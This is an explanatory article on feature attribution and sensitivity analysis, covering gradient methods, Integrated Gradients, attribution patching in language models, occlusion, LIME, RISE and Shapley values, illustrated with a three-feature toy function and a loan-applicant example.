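# Local and global explanations of how a model responds to large input changes

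## What it means to explain a model's response to changed inputs

A predictive model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. A bank's credit model takes in income, debts and payment history and returns a score. An image classifier takes in pixels and returns a number for each label it can assign, and a climate simulator takes in emissions and physical parameters and returns temperatures. People who rely on such models often need to know which inputs account for an output and how it would change if the inputs were different. Two fields have methods to answer these questions. Explainable AI developed around machine-learning models, and its best-known methods produce local explanations, which concern the output at or around one input. Sensitivity analysis developed around simulators in engineering and the environmental sciences. Its global branch scores the inputs by their influence on the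 output over the whole range of conditions that could occur.

### Models and simulators as functions

For this purpose, a trained model and a simulator are both functions that take a list of numbers and return a number. *The future of sensitivity analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes data-driven models, which map inputs directly to outputs, from mechanistic models, which solve equations for the underlying processes, such as the flow of water through soil. Both kinds fit this description. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) extends this view to agent-based simulators, in which many simulated individuals follow behavioural rules and no overall equation exists. Anyone who can run the function can change an input and observe the output without knowing how the function computes it.

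Each input to the function is a *feature*, such as a pixel, a word, a column in a table, or a simulator parameter. Sensitivity analysts usually call it a "factor". If a model returns several numbers, the analyst picks one to explain. For a classifier, this is usually the raw score of a single label.

The likeness has limits. Razavi and colleagues point out that the user of a simulator can run any combination of inputs and will usually get the same output each time. Machine-learning data contain measurement error and include only the combinations that happened to be observed. A model may therefore have been trained on almost no data from large parts of its input space, which matters a great deal when someone changes its inputs.

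### Three different questions

In an example from *CID* (2025), a paper on measuring feature importance, a bank's model rejects a loan application from a man called Peter. At least three people might want an explanation, and they would not all want the same one.

Peter may want to know what mattered for this rejection. An *attribution* is a score for how much a feature contributed to one output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a *baseline*, the reference input with which the method compares the case. They reason that people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the cause's absence. For object recognition, they suggest an all-black image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including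 the population average, a sample from the training data, and a blurred copy of the picture.

The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. If Peter earns exactly what the average applicant earns, his income cannot account for any of the gap between his score and the average applicant's. If he is compared with the average *successful* applicant, who earns more, his income may account for most of the gap, and neither answer is wrong. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions of this kind, and that anyone who reports a ranking of features should report the assumptions with it.

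Peter's adviser may care more about what would change the decision. In the example from *CID*, Peter would receive the loan if he earned 10,000 more per year. The bank can check this by running the model once more with the higher income. An attribution score for income is a share of the difference between Peter's case and a baseline, and it does not by itself show how the output would change if his income rose. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attributions with the effects of interventions as a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings. A higher income may change the model's prediction, but whether it would make Peter more likely to repay is a causal question that the bank cannot answer from the model alone.

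The bank's regulator may want to know which features drive the scores across everyone likely to apply, rather than Peter's score in particular. That requires an *input distribution*, which describes how likely different inputs are. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the features over that distribution and measures each one's effect on the output. According to *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, a tribute by Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), the mathematician behind the field's best-known measures was motivated by the question of how much of the uncertainty in the output each uncertain input causes.

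Researchers can easily choose a tool that answers one of these questions when their problem involves another. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 71% used feature attribution, the most popular class of method, and respondents named 16 different techniques within it. Just over half said they had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research backing. The sample was small, and people who like explanations were probably more likely to respond, but the results suggest that convenience often determines which question researchers and practitioners end up answering.

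Global explanations cannot replace local ones either. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) notes that global sensitivity analysis gives limited insight into individual cases, or into whether a feature pushes the output up or down. A regulator could know that income dominates the scores overall and still have nothing useful to tell Peter about his own score.

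### A small function to work with

A function with three features is enough to make the problem concrete:

f = x1 + 3·x2·x3

The features are independent and uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, and the output can take any value from −4 to 4.

The slope of f for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone moves by a tiny amount. The slopes are 1 for x1, 3·x3 for x2, and 3·x2 for x3, so at the centre, where all three features are zero, they are (1, 0, 0). This makes x2 and x3 look irrelevant. Moving x2 alone from 0 to 1 seems to confirm it, because x3 is still zero, so the product of the two stays zero and the output does not change. The same happens when x3 moves alone.

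Moving both to 1 raises the output by 3, and moving one to 1 and the other to −1 lowers it by 3. The feature x1, which looked like the only one that mattered, can shift the output by at most 1 in either direction.

The slopes miss an *interaction*, the part of an effect that appears only when two or more features change together. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) calculates it for a pair of features by subtracting the effects of changing each one alone from the effect of changing both. For the move from the centre to x2 = x3 = 1, that gives 3 − 0 − 0 = 3, so the whole effect is interaction.

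### Large changes and realistic changes

Near any point, a smooth function behaves almost like a straight line, and the slopes describe that line. At the centre of the example, the straight-line approximation is x1, and its error is 3·x2·x3. If x2 and x3 each move by 0.1, the error is only 0.03. Moving them ten times as far, by 1 each, makes the error 3, which is a hundred times as large.

A change is *large* when it moves the input outside the region where the straight-line approximation is as accurate as the analyst needs. Whether a change is large therefore depends on the model and the starting point as well as the size of the change. No change is large for a perfectly linear model, but a change of a few hundred dollars in income might be large for a lender's model with a sharp cut-off. The *perturbation scale* is the size of the input change over which an analyst measures an effect.

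A change is *realistic* when the features move together as they do in the world. Homes with more rooms tend to have more floor space, so raising the number of rooms to twenty while leaving the floor area at thirty square metres is unrealistic. A price model will still return a number for such a home. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, treat such numbers with suspicion because the model has little or no training data in that region, so its prediction there is an extrapolation that does not reflect any process that generated the data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) criticises a popular family of methods that shuffle one feature's values among the cases, which breaks its link with the other features. The paper argues that the resulting importance scores are misleading when the features are correlated and the learning method is flexible.

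Scholbeck and colleagues also record a reply to this, which is that an extrapolated prediction still accurately shows what the model does, and someone looking for faults may want that. It seems best to decide based on the intended use. If a broken sensor or a typing error could feed the model a thirty-square-metre home with twenty rooms, that combination belongs in the input distribution. Otherwise, an importance score that depends on it describes behaviour nobody will encounter.

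Correlation is a property of the inputs, regardless of what the model does with them, while interaction is a property of the function. The running example has a strong interaction and no correlation. A model that only adds a term for floor area to a term for rooms has no interaction, even though floor area and rooms are correlated. Razavi and colleagues warned in their 2021 paper that nearly all applications of sensitivity analysis assume uncorrelated inputs, and that ignoring real correlations can bias the results or even make them false.

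The small function is an easy test because its features are uncorrelated. Many methods must replace the value of a feature that they treat as absent. Fumagalli and colleagues describe three options: a fixed baseline value, a random draw that ignores the features still present, or a random draw from values that occur alongside them. They prove that the two random draws give the same result when features are independent. If the function is also linear in each feature while the others stay fixed, a baseline at the average gives that result as well. The running example meets both conditions, so as long as the baseline is at the centre, any disagreement between methods on this function must come from something other than how they fill in absent features.

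The input distribution can also change after the analysis. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs used to train or study a model and those it receives later. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as a mismatch between the training and test distributions, and treats it mainly as a threat to accuracy. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes one common form, covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship between an input and its correct answer does not.

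Global analysis has a second problem, even if the model remains perfectly accurate, because a global score depends on both the function and the distribution of its inputs. Suppose that x2 and x3 ranged only between −0.1 and 0.1 when an analyst studied the example. Their product could then move the output by at most 0.03, and the analyst would reasonably report that only x1 mattered. If the two features later spread out to their full range, that report would be badly wrong, even though f had not changed.

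### How two fields came to study the same thing

Sensitivity analysis predates modern computers. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) begins in 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for variables that are not linearly related. In the 1920s and 1930s Ronald Fisher formalised the design of experiments. By the 1950s experimenters widely used factorial designs, varying several factors at several levels to detect interactions as well as separate effects.

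Computers then let researchers replace field experiments with simulations, which were easy to repeat and free of measurement noise. In 1978 Holling and Walters wrote that reliable results required analysts to vary the parameters simultaneously over a wide range of uncertainty. In 1993 Sobol' published his method for dividing an output's variance among the inputs, and by the end of the decade a community had formed around "global" sensitivity analysis. Its methods have spread slowly. In a collection of 16,513 publications on sensitivity analysis up to 2022, Tarantola and colleagues found that only about a fifth used global methods. Local approaches still dominate practically every discipline. They often change one factor at a time, which can miss interactions like the one in the running example.

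Razavi and colleagues cite studies from the mid-1990s that applied local sensitivity analysis to neural networks. But machine learning developed many of its later methods separately. Scholbeck and colleagues trace one case back to 1948, when Wassily Hoeffding showed how to split a function into terms for single features, pairs of features and so on. Sobol' built on this decomposition. In 2001 Jerome Friedman redeveloped the approach for machine learning as partial dependence, which shows the effect of one feature by averaging the model's output over the others. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players, also entered the two fields independently, through Art Owen's work in sensitivity analysis in 2014 and Lundberg and colleagues' work in machine learning in 2017.

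Scholbeck and colleagues conclude from this history that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis. They describe machine learning as a chain of functions. A learning algorithm turns data and settings into a model, the model turns features into predictions, and an explanation method turns the model, some data and its own settings into an explanation. On their account, every interpretation method measures how the output of some function in this chain responds to its inputs. Researchers in each field can therefore use the other's methods. Engineers can try machine learning's attribution methods on a physics simulator, and machine-learning researchers can apply Sobol's measures to an image classifier. An analyst can also study how sensitive an explanation is to the settings of the method that produced it.

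They also want machine learning researchers to state their purpose first, as sensitivity analysts do. Those analysts distinguish "factor prioritisation", finding the most influential inputs, from "factor fixing", finding inputs that can safely be held constant, and choose measures to suit their purpose.

This is hard to dispute as a formal claim, partly because it relies on a broad definition of sensitivity analysis as the study of how inputs influence outputs. That breadth also limits what the claim can settle. Sensitivity analysis has its own local and global branches, and Razavi and colleagues acknowledge that its methods sometimes give conflicting results for the same problem because they start from different ideas of what sensitivity is. A slope at Peter's application and a score for income across all applicants may both be forms of sensitivity analysis, but they answer different questions.

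Palar and colleagues reported in April 2026 that explainable AI has largely developed separately from surrogate modelling, the practice of fitting a fast model to a slow simulator and studying the fast one. They recommend applying both global and local methods to the same model, starting with a global analysis to find the dominant inputs and check that the model behaves sensibly overall, then using local attributions at the points that matter most, such as a design close to failure.

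## Gradient attribution and how far from the input it holds

The simplest attribution scores in use are slopes, like those that made x2 and x3 look irrelevant at the centre of the running example. The list of slopes, one for each feature, is the *gradient*. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back through the layers using the chain rule. One forward pass and one backward pass give the slopes for every feature, whereas nudging each pixel of a 100-by-100 image separately would take 10,000 forward passes.

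The gradient is also correct for small enough changes wherever the function is smooth. But Peter's adviser wants to know about an extra 10,000 a year, and he or she can't tell from the gradient alone whether 10,000 is small enough.

### From slopes to scores

For an image classifier, the plain method takes the score S that the network gives to one label and reports its slopes at the picture x:

M(x) = ∂S/∂x

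*Propagating Transparency* (Somani, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) describes this as approximating the network by a linear formula, S(x) ≈ w·x + b, whose weights w are the slopes at that picture. The method needs access to the network's internals and an output that varies gradually with the input. It is useless on models built from decision trees, because their output changes in steps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

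*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the feature's value, giving x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. In a linear model this product is what the feature adds to the output, so Sundararajan and colleagues call it a reasonable starting point for networks. It works less well when features interact. At (1, 1, 1) the running example has slopes of (1, 3, 3), so the scores are also (1, 3, 3). They add up to 7 although the output is 4, because the method counts the product 3·x2·x3 twice, once for each feature in it.

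In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out a second side effect of multiplying by the input. A pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. If 0 stands for black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

Their own method deals with noisy maps. They moved an image gradually towards a copy so similar that a person could not tell the two apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the slopes for a single pixel changed significantly. *SmoothGrad* therefore adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting gradients:

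SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got good maps when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They had no ground truth and judged the maps by eye, so it is unclear whether the smoother maps predict the network's behaviour any better.

At the centre of the running example, SmoothGrad gives (1, 0, 0), the same as the plain gradient, however large the noise. The slope for x2 is 3·x3, which is positive as often as negative under symmetric noise and so averages zero. The slope for x3 averages zero for the same reason. Global methods that average slopes over the whole input range usually square them or take their absolute values first, so that positive and negative slopes don't cancel.

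### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

*Integrated Gradients* averages the slopes along the straight line from a baseline b to the input x, then multiplies each average by the distance that feature has moved:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + t·(x − b)) dt

Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calls. The method needs the same access to the model as the plain gradient, plus a baseline. Unlike the plain gradient, it satisfies *completeness*, meaning that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

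For the running example at (1, 1, 1), with the centre as baseline, all three features equal t along the line, so the slopes are (1, 3t, 3t). Their averages are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, and each feature moves by 1, so the scores are (1, 1.5, 1.5). They sum to 4, which matches the rise in output from 0 to 4. The method splits the effect of the interaction equally between x2 and x3.

If the baseline is moved to (−1, −1, −1), the slopes for x2 and x3 run from −3 to 3 along the line and average zero. The slope for x1 is still 1 and x1 changes by 2, so the scores are (2, 0, 0). These scores also satisfy completeness, because the output is −1 + 3 = 2 at this baseline and 4 at the input. x2 and x3 shared three quarters of the credit with the previous baseline, but now they get none. Their product x2·x3 falls to zero and recovers along the line, so it has the same value at both ends and no net effect on the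 output.

One way to avoid choosing a single baseline is to average over many. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines Integrated Gradients this way, with a distribution of baselines instead of a single point. If the baselines for the running example come from its own input distribution, the scores at (1, 1, 1) are again (1, 1.5, 1.5). Using a distribution makes the comparison explicit, but it also makes the scores depend on how the model behaves far from the case explained. Bilodeau and colleagues identify this dependence as an extra source of failure in their proof that complete, linear methods can do no better than guessing about nearby changes.

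The straight line is also a choice. A path from the centre that raises x2 to 1 before x3 moves gives (1, 0, 3), which is also complete. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Those axioms constrain how the method divides a difference in output, but they do not determine the baseline.

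### How the error grows

Taylor's theorem gives the error of the gradient's prediction. If the input moves from x by a step δ, then for a smooth function

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∇f(x)·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term on the right is the gradient's prediction, the sum of each slope times that feature's step. H is the *Hessian*, a table of how quickly each slope changes as each feature moves, so the second term measures curvature in the direction of the step and grows with the square of the step size. The remainder grows with the cube of the step size and matters when the curvature changes along the step.

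In the running example, the remainder is zero and the second term, the curvature term, is 3·δ2·δ3. This term is zero if only one feature moves, which is why moving x2 or x3 alone seemed to confirm the slopes. The formula also explains the 7 that gradient times input produced. From (1, 1, 1) to the centre, the gradient predicts a fall of 7 in the output, but the output falls by only 4. The curvature term accounts for the difference of 3.

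### Flat stretches and kinks

Many networks consist largely of *ReLU* units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use one such unit to build the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to x, even though increasing x from 0 raised the output from 0 to 1. This is *saturation*, in which a feature has a strong effect overall but almost none near the input where the slope is measured. For example, if a loan applicant's income is far above the lender's cut-off, income could get a score of zero even though it secured the loan.

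Integrated Gradients from x = 0 gives the correct total of 1, because half of its path crosses the rising stretch. SmoothGrad at x = 2 detects the slope only if its noise reaches the rising stretch. It gives practically zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 and about 0.16 with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient at x = 0 overestimates the change. Its slope of 1 predicts that moving to x = 2 will raise the output by 2, twice the real increase.

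Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network is exactly linear, and the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a step of any size. When the input crosses into a region where a different set of units is on, the slopes change abruptly. The Taylor formula cannot be used to predict this change, because the curvature is zero everywhere inside a region and the slopes change only at the boundaries. The gradient is therefore guaranteed to hold only as far as the nearest boundary. Smilkov and colleagues saw slopes change between indistinguishable images, which suggests that in an image network this boundary can be closer than any change a person would notice.

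### Tests inside language models

A good test of the gradient needs large changes with known effects, and research on the inner workings of language models provides thousands of them. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, such as one in which Michael gives a drink to Jessica and another with different names. The researcher then reruns the first prompt, replaces one component's *activation* (the numbers it computes) with its value from the second prompt, and records how the output changes. This takes a separate forward pass for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

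*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates the same effects with a gradient. If a is the original activation, a′ its replacement and M the output measure, the estimate is (a′ − a)·∇M(a). This is the first term of the Taylor formula, applied to an activation instead of an input feature. Two forward passes and one backward pass produce the estimates for all components. The steps have a realistic size because the model computes the replacement values itself. However, the replacement comes from one prompt and the surrounding activations from another, a combination the model may never produce by itself.

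In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) patched the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The gradient estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.53, from which they concluded that the gradient makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But with a correlation this weak, scatter alone would produce a slope of about a half, so this does not establish a general overestimate. They had better evidence of overestimation for the most extreme points, where the effect levelled off as they moved the activation gradually towards its replacement, so the initial gradient gave too large an estimate. The estimates were more useful for ranking connections than for measuring the size of their effects. Keeping the connections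 with the highest scores recovered the parts that earlier researchers had identified by hand, overall more accurately than a slower method based on real patching.

Later measurements show that accuracy depends heavily on what the researcher replaces. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared estimates with real patches on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must work out who receives an object. They looked at the attention blocks, which move information between words, the MLP blocks, which process each word's position separately, and the residual stream, the running total to which both add their results. These are some of the correlations they found:

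| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

These numbers can't be predicted from the method's formula, and a good result for one model is weak evidence about another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.089 for π0.5, a model that controls robots, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers changed the direction in an instruction, the gradient predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change they tried, but the actual effect was negative.

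Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the errors in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest real effects in each combination, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects. It was largest on tasks that involved recalling a fact, at 42% to 69%, compared with 15% to 22% on the task of identifying a recipient. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, since the factual prompts replaced a word with a random one, while the recipient prompts only swapped names.

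### Where the errors come from

Kramár and colleagues traced the most serious misses to saturation and cancellation. Saturation occurs because attention uses a function that levels off when nearly all the weight is on one word, so its slope there is almost zero even if the replacement would shift the weight elsewhere. Cancellation occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly offsets its effect through later components. A small error in one of these effects can then make the estimate far too small.

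Nanda had suspected that layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, was making the estimates for the residual stream inaccurate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this by comparing GPT-2 Small with a version retrained to work without the step. The estimates were hardly any better without it, so layer normalisation cannot be the main cause of the errors in that model.

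Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to later layers. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole output, which includes the effect of later layers on the neuron's signal. The two had almost no correlation, and the output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. Inspecting the part of the network where the change happens is therefore a poor way to judge a gradient, because the curvature mostly comes from elsewhere.

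Their remedy computes the term ½·δᵀHδ for the whole network and adds it to the estimate, which requires a second backward pass for each component. On a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B, it cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. On the recipient task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the steps were so large that the neglected higher-order terms dominated. Splitting each step into five and correcting every part reduced the error to 18%.

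None of these methods helped much on factual recall. In principle, integrating the gradient along the whole path from a to a′ gives the exact effect, because only one component changes and, by completeness, its attribution equals the entire difference. With ten steps, the error on factual recall in Pythia-410M was still 64%, compared with 69% for the plain gradient. Either ten steps were far too few or something besides curvature contributes to the measured error.

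Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead change the backward pass, treating some of the nonlinear parts, such as the divisor in layer normalisation, as constants. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with real patching from 0.006 to 0.956 without extra computation. Their rules come from a family of methods that Sundararajan and colleagues rejected in 2017 because the methods can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. That objection still holds in principle, but here the modified rules predict real changes much better than the gradient, which gives such networks the same scores. However, the correlations for Qwen2-7B reached only 0.55 to 0.62.

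### Using the gradient to decide what to measure

Kramár and colleagues use the gradient as a filter. They rank all the components by their estimated effects, then actually patch the highest-ranked ones, which exposes any overestimates. On Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, they found the most important components with less compute than any gradient-free alternative they tried. They expect the method to work best for small components such as single neurons, because replacing one changes the network's activations only slightly. For whole layers, they recommend patching each one directly, since there are few of them.

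Filtering by gradient can miss an important component because the gradient ranks it too low to be checked. In Zhang and Wang's test, a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest real effect, but the gradient underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. They propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate, and flag estimates that score above 0.3. This head scored 1.32. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

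The amount of checking needed varies by task. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) counted how many neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B they had to actually patch, starting with those with the largest estimates, to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect. They needed 32 neurons for making a verb agree with its subject and 5,664 for completing a fact.

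They also found that errors within one prompt tend to be in the same direction, so a small representative sample of real patches can correct the estimates for unmeasured components. With 256 real patches per layer, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates, and it still helped in a model with 32 billion parameters. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was riskier, because it cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion but increased it by 52% on the recipient task in Qwen2.5-7B.

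## Perturbation attribution around a single input

Perturbation attribution applies the idea behind activation patching to a model's inputs. It hides or alters some features of an input, runs the model on the altered copies, and uses the outputs to compute a score for each feature. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. Its main drawback is that it has to run the model many times.

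In perturbation attribution, the analyst can alter the input as much as they like, but then has to condense many outputs into one number per feature. This summary can lose an effect of a large change that the altered inputs revealed. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 published methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the results.

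### Occlusion

The simplest method hides one part of the input at a time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position, to test whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings. When the square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and "tennis ball" became the most likely label.

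The *occlusion* score is the resulting drop in output:

occlusion_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

Moving each feature to its baseline one at a time takes one forward pass per feature, plus one for the original input. Each feature's score is the exact effect on the output of moving that feature alone to the baseline.

In the running example at (1, 1, 1), the output is 4. Setting x1 to zero reduces it to 3, while setting either x2 or x3 to zero reduces it to 1. The scores are therefore (1, 3, 3), the same as for gradient times input. Occlusion also counts the product twice, because setting either x2 or x3 to zero makes it zero.

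Occlusion can also give parts of an input too little credit. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) point out in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* that hiding one part of a face may barely affect a classifier, while hiding two parts together affects it a lot. Both parts then get low scores when they are hidden one at a time.

### LIME

*LIME*, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, alters many features at once. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are *superpixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then makes many copies with random parts switched off, by deleting the words or turning the superpixels grey, and runs the model on each copy. Every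 copy gets a weight that falls with its distance D from the original:

weight = exp(−D²/σ²)

Finally, LIME fits a linear formula to the weighted outputs, usually after selecting a few parts to keep the explanation short. Each part's coefficient is its score, which estimates how much the part's presence adds to the output, averaged over the weighted copies. The width σ sets the perturbation scale.

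LIME can expose serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that was 94% accurate at telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It gave high scores to irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 perturbed copies took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

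Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the default version for tables works differently. It divides each feature's values into bins, four by default, then draws a random bin for every feature and a value within that bin. The linear formula uses only whether each value falls in the same bin as the original. Peter's score for income would therefore describe the effect of being in his income band, rather than the effect of earning an extra 10,000 a year. Two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, but the explanation can change completely when a feature's value crosses a bin boundary. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that a coefficient can become zero at certain kernel widths.

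A simpler version for numerical features skips the bins, adds random noise to the case and fits a straight line to the outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that with normally distributed noise, and no penalty for using many features, this gives the same scores as SmoothGrad once there are enough samples. If a is a noisy copy of the case, then

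score_i = cov(f(a), a_i) / σ²

where cov is the covariance and σ² the variance of the noise. At the centre of the running example, the scores are therefore (1, 0, 0) at every width, as they were for SmoothGrad. The same holds for any other symmetric noise that is independent across features, because the product x2·x3 is then uncorrelated with both x2 and x3.

Many of these noisy copies change both x2 and x3, so the model's outputs for them include the interaction, which the straight line cannot represent. If the noise is uniform between −h and h, the line accounts for 1/(1 + 3h²) of the variance in the output. That is 97% when h is 0.1 and only 25% when h is 1, yet the scores are identical. An analyst who looked only at the scores could not tell that the explanation no longer describes the function well.

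Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated that a linear formula might not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear near the case, and they suggested measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user. An analyst could also add the product x2·x3 to the formula, where it would get its correct coefficient of 3. This is easy with three features, but an image with 100 superpixels has 4,950 pairs.

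Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including occlusion, LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all fit linear formulas to the model, but over different neighbourhoods of the case. They also prove that if the model is not linear, any such explanation fits badly in some neighbourhood, even if it fits well in the one used to produce it. In the running example, every linear formula is wrong by at least 3 at some corner of the input range. The analyst therefore has to choose where the explanation should hold before choosing a method.

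### RISE

*RISE*, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed for images, uses averages instead of a regression. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks that darken some regions and leave others visible. The score of a pixel is the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

RISE(pixel) = E[ f(masked image) | pixel visible ]

RISE adds up the masks, weighting each by the model's output for that masked image, and divides the total by the number of masks times their average brightness. Masking every pixel independently would create far too many combinations, and tiny changes to scattered pixels can greatly alter a network's confidence. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore switched each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, then enlarged the grid to the size of the image with soft edges and a random shift. They used 4,000 masks per image for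 one network and 8,000 for another. In one photograph of several sheep, they used the resulting map to trace a mistaken "cow" label to a black sheep.

If RISE hides each feature of the running example half the time by setting it to zero, the scores at (1, 1, 1) are (1.75, 2, 2). A feature that the function ignored would still score 1.25, the average output over all masks, so these scores are easy to misread. Subtracting from each score the average output when that feature is hidden gives (1, 1.5, 1.5), which are the Shapley values in this case. Fel and colleagues replace the on-or-off masks with continuous ones to calculate Sobol's global measures on a single image.

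### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values treat the features as players who join a game one after another. Each feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins, taken over every possible order:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S join before i. v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the case and the others take values from a *background*, a set or distribution of reference cases.

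In the running example at (1, 1, 1), with the input distribution as background, x1 always adds 1. If x2 joins before x3, it adds nothing, because x3 still varies around zero and the product averages zero. If x2 joins after x3, it adds 3. Both orders are equally likely, so x2 scores 1.5, and so does x3. The scores (1, 1.5, 1.5) add up to 4, which is the output for this input minus the average output of 0. Occlusion gives (1, 3, 3) because it measures what each feature adds when it joins last, so it counts the product's contribution of 3 twice, once for x2 and once for x3.

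Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call their version *SHAP*. They prove that for a given v, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the output being explained, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

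An exact calculation needs all 2^M sets, which is over a million for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's *KernelSHAP* instead samples sets and fits a linear formula, as LIME does, but with these weights:

weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s)·s·(M − s) ]

Here, s is the number of features that keep their original values, and C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a set of five. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up correctly. Each sampled set requires one forward pass per background case.

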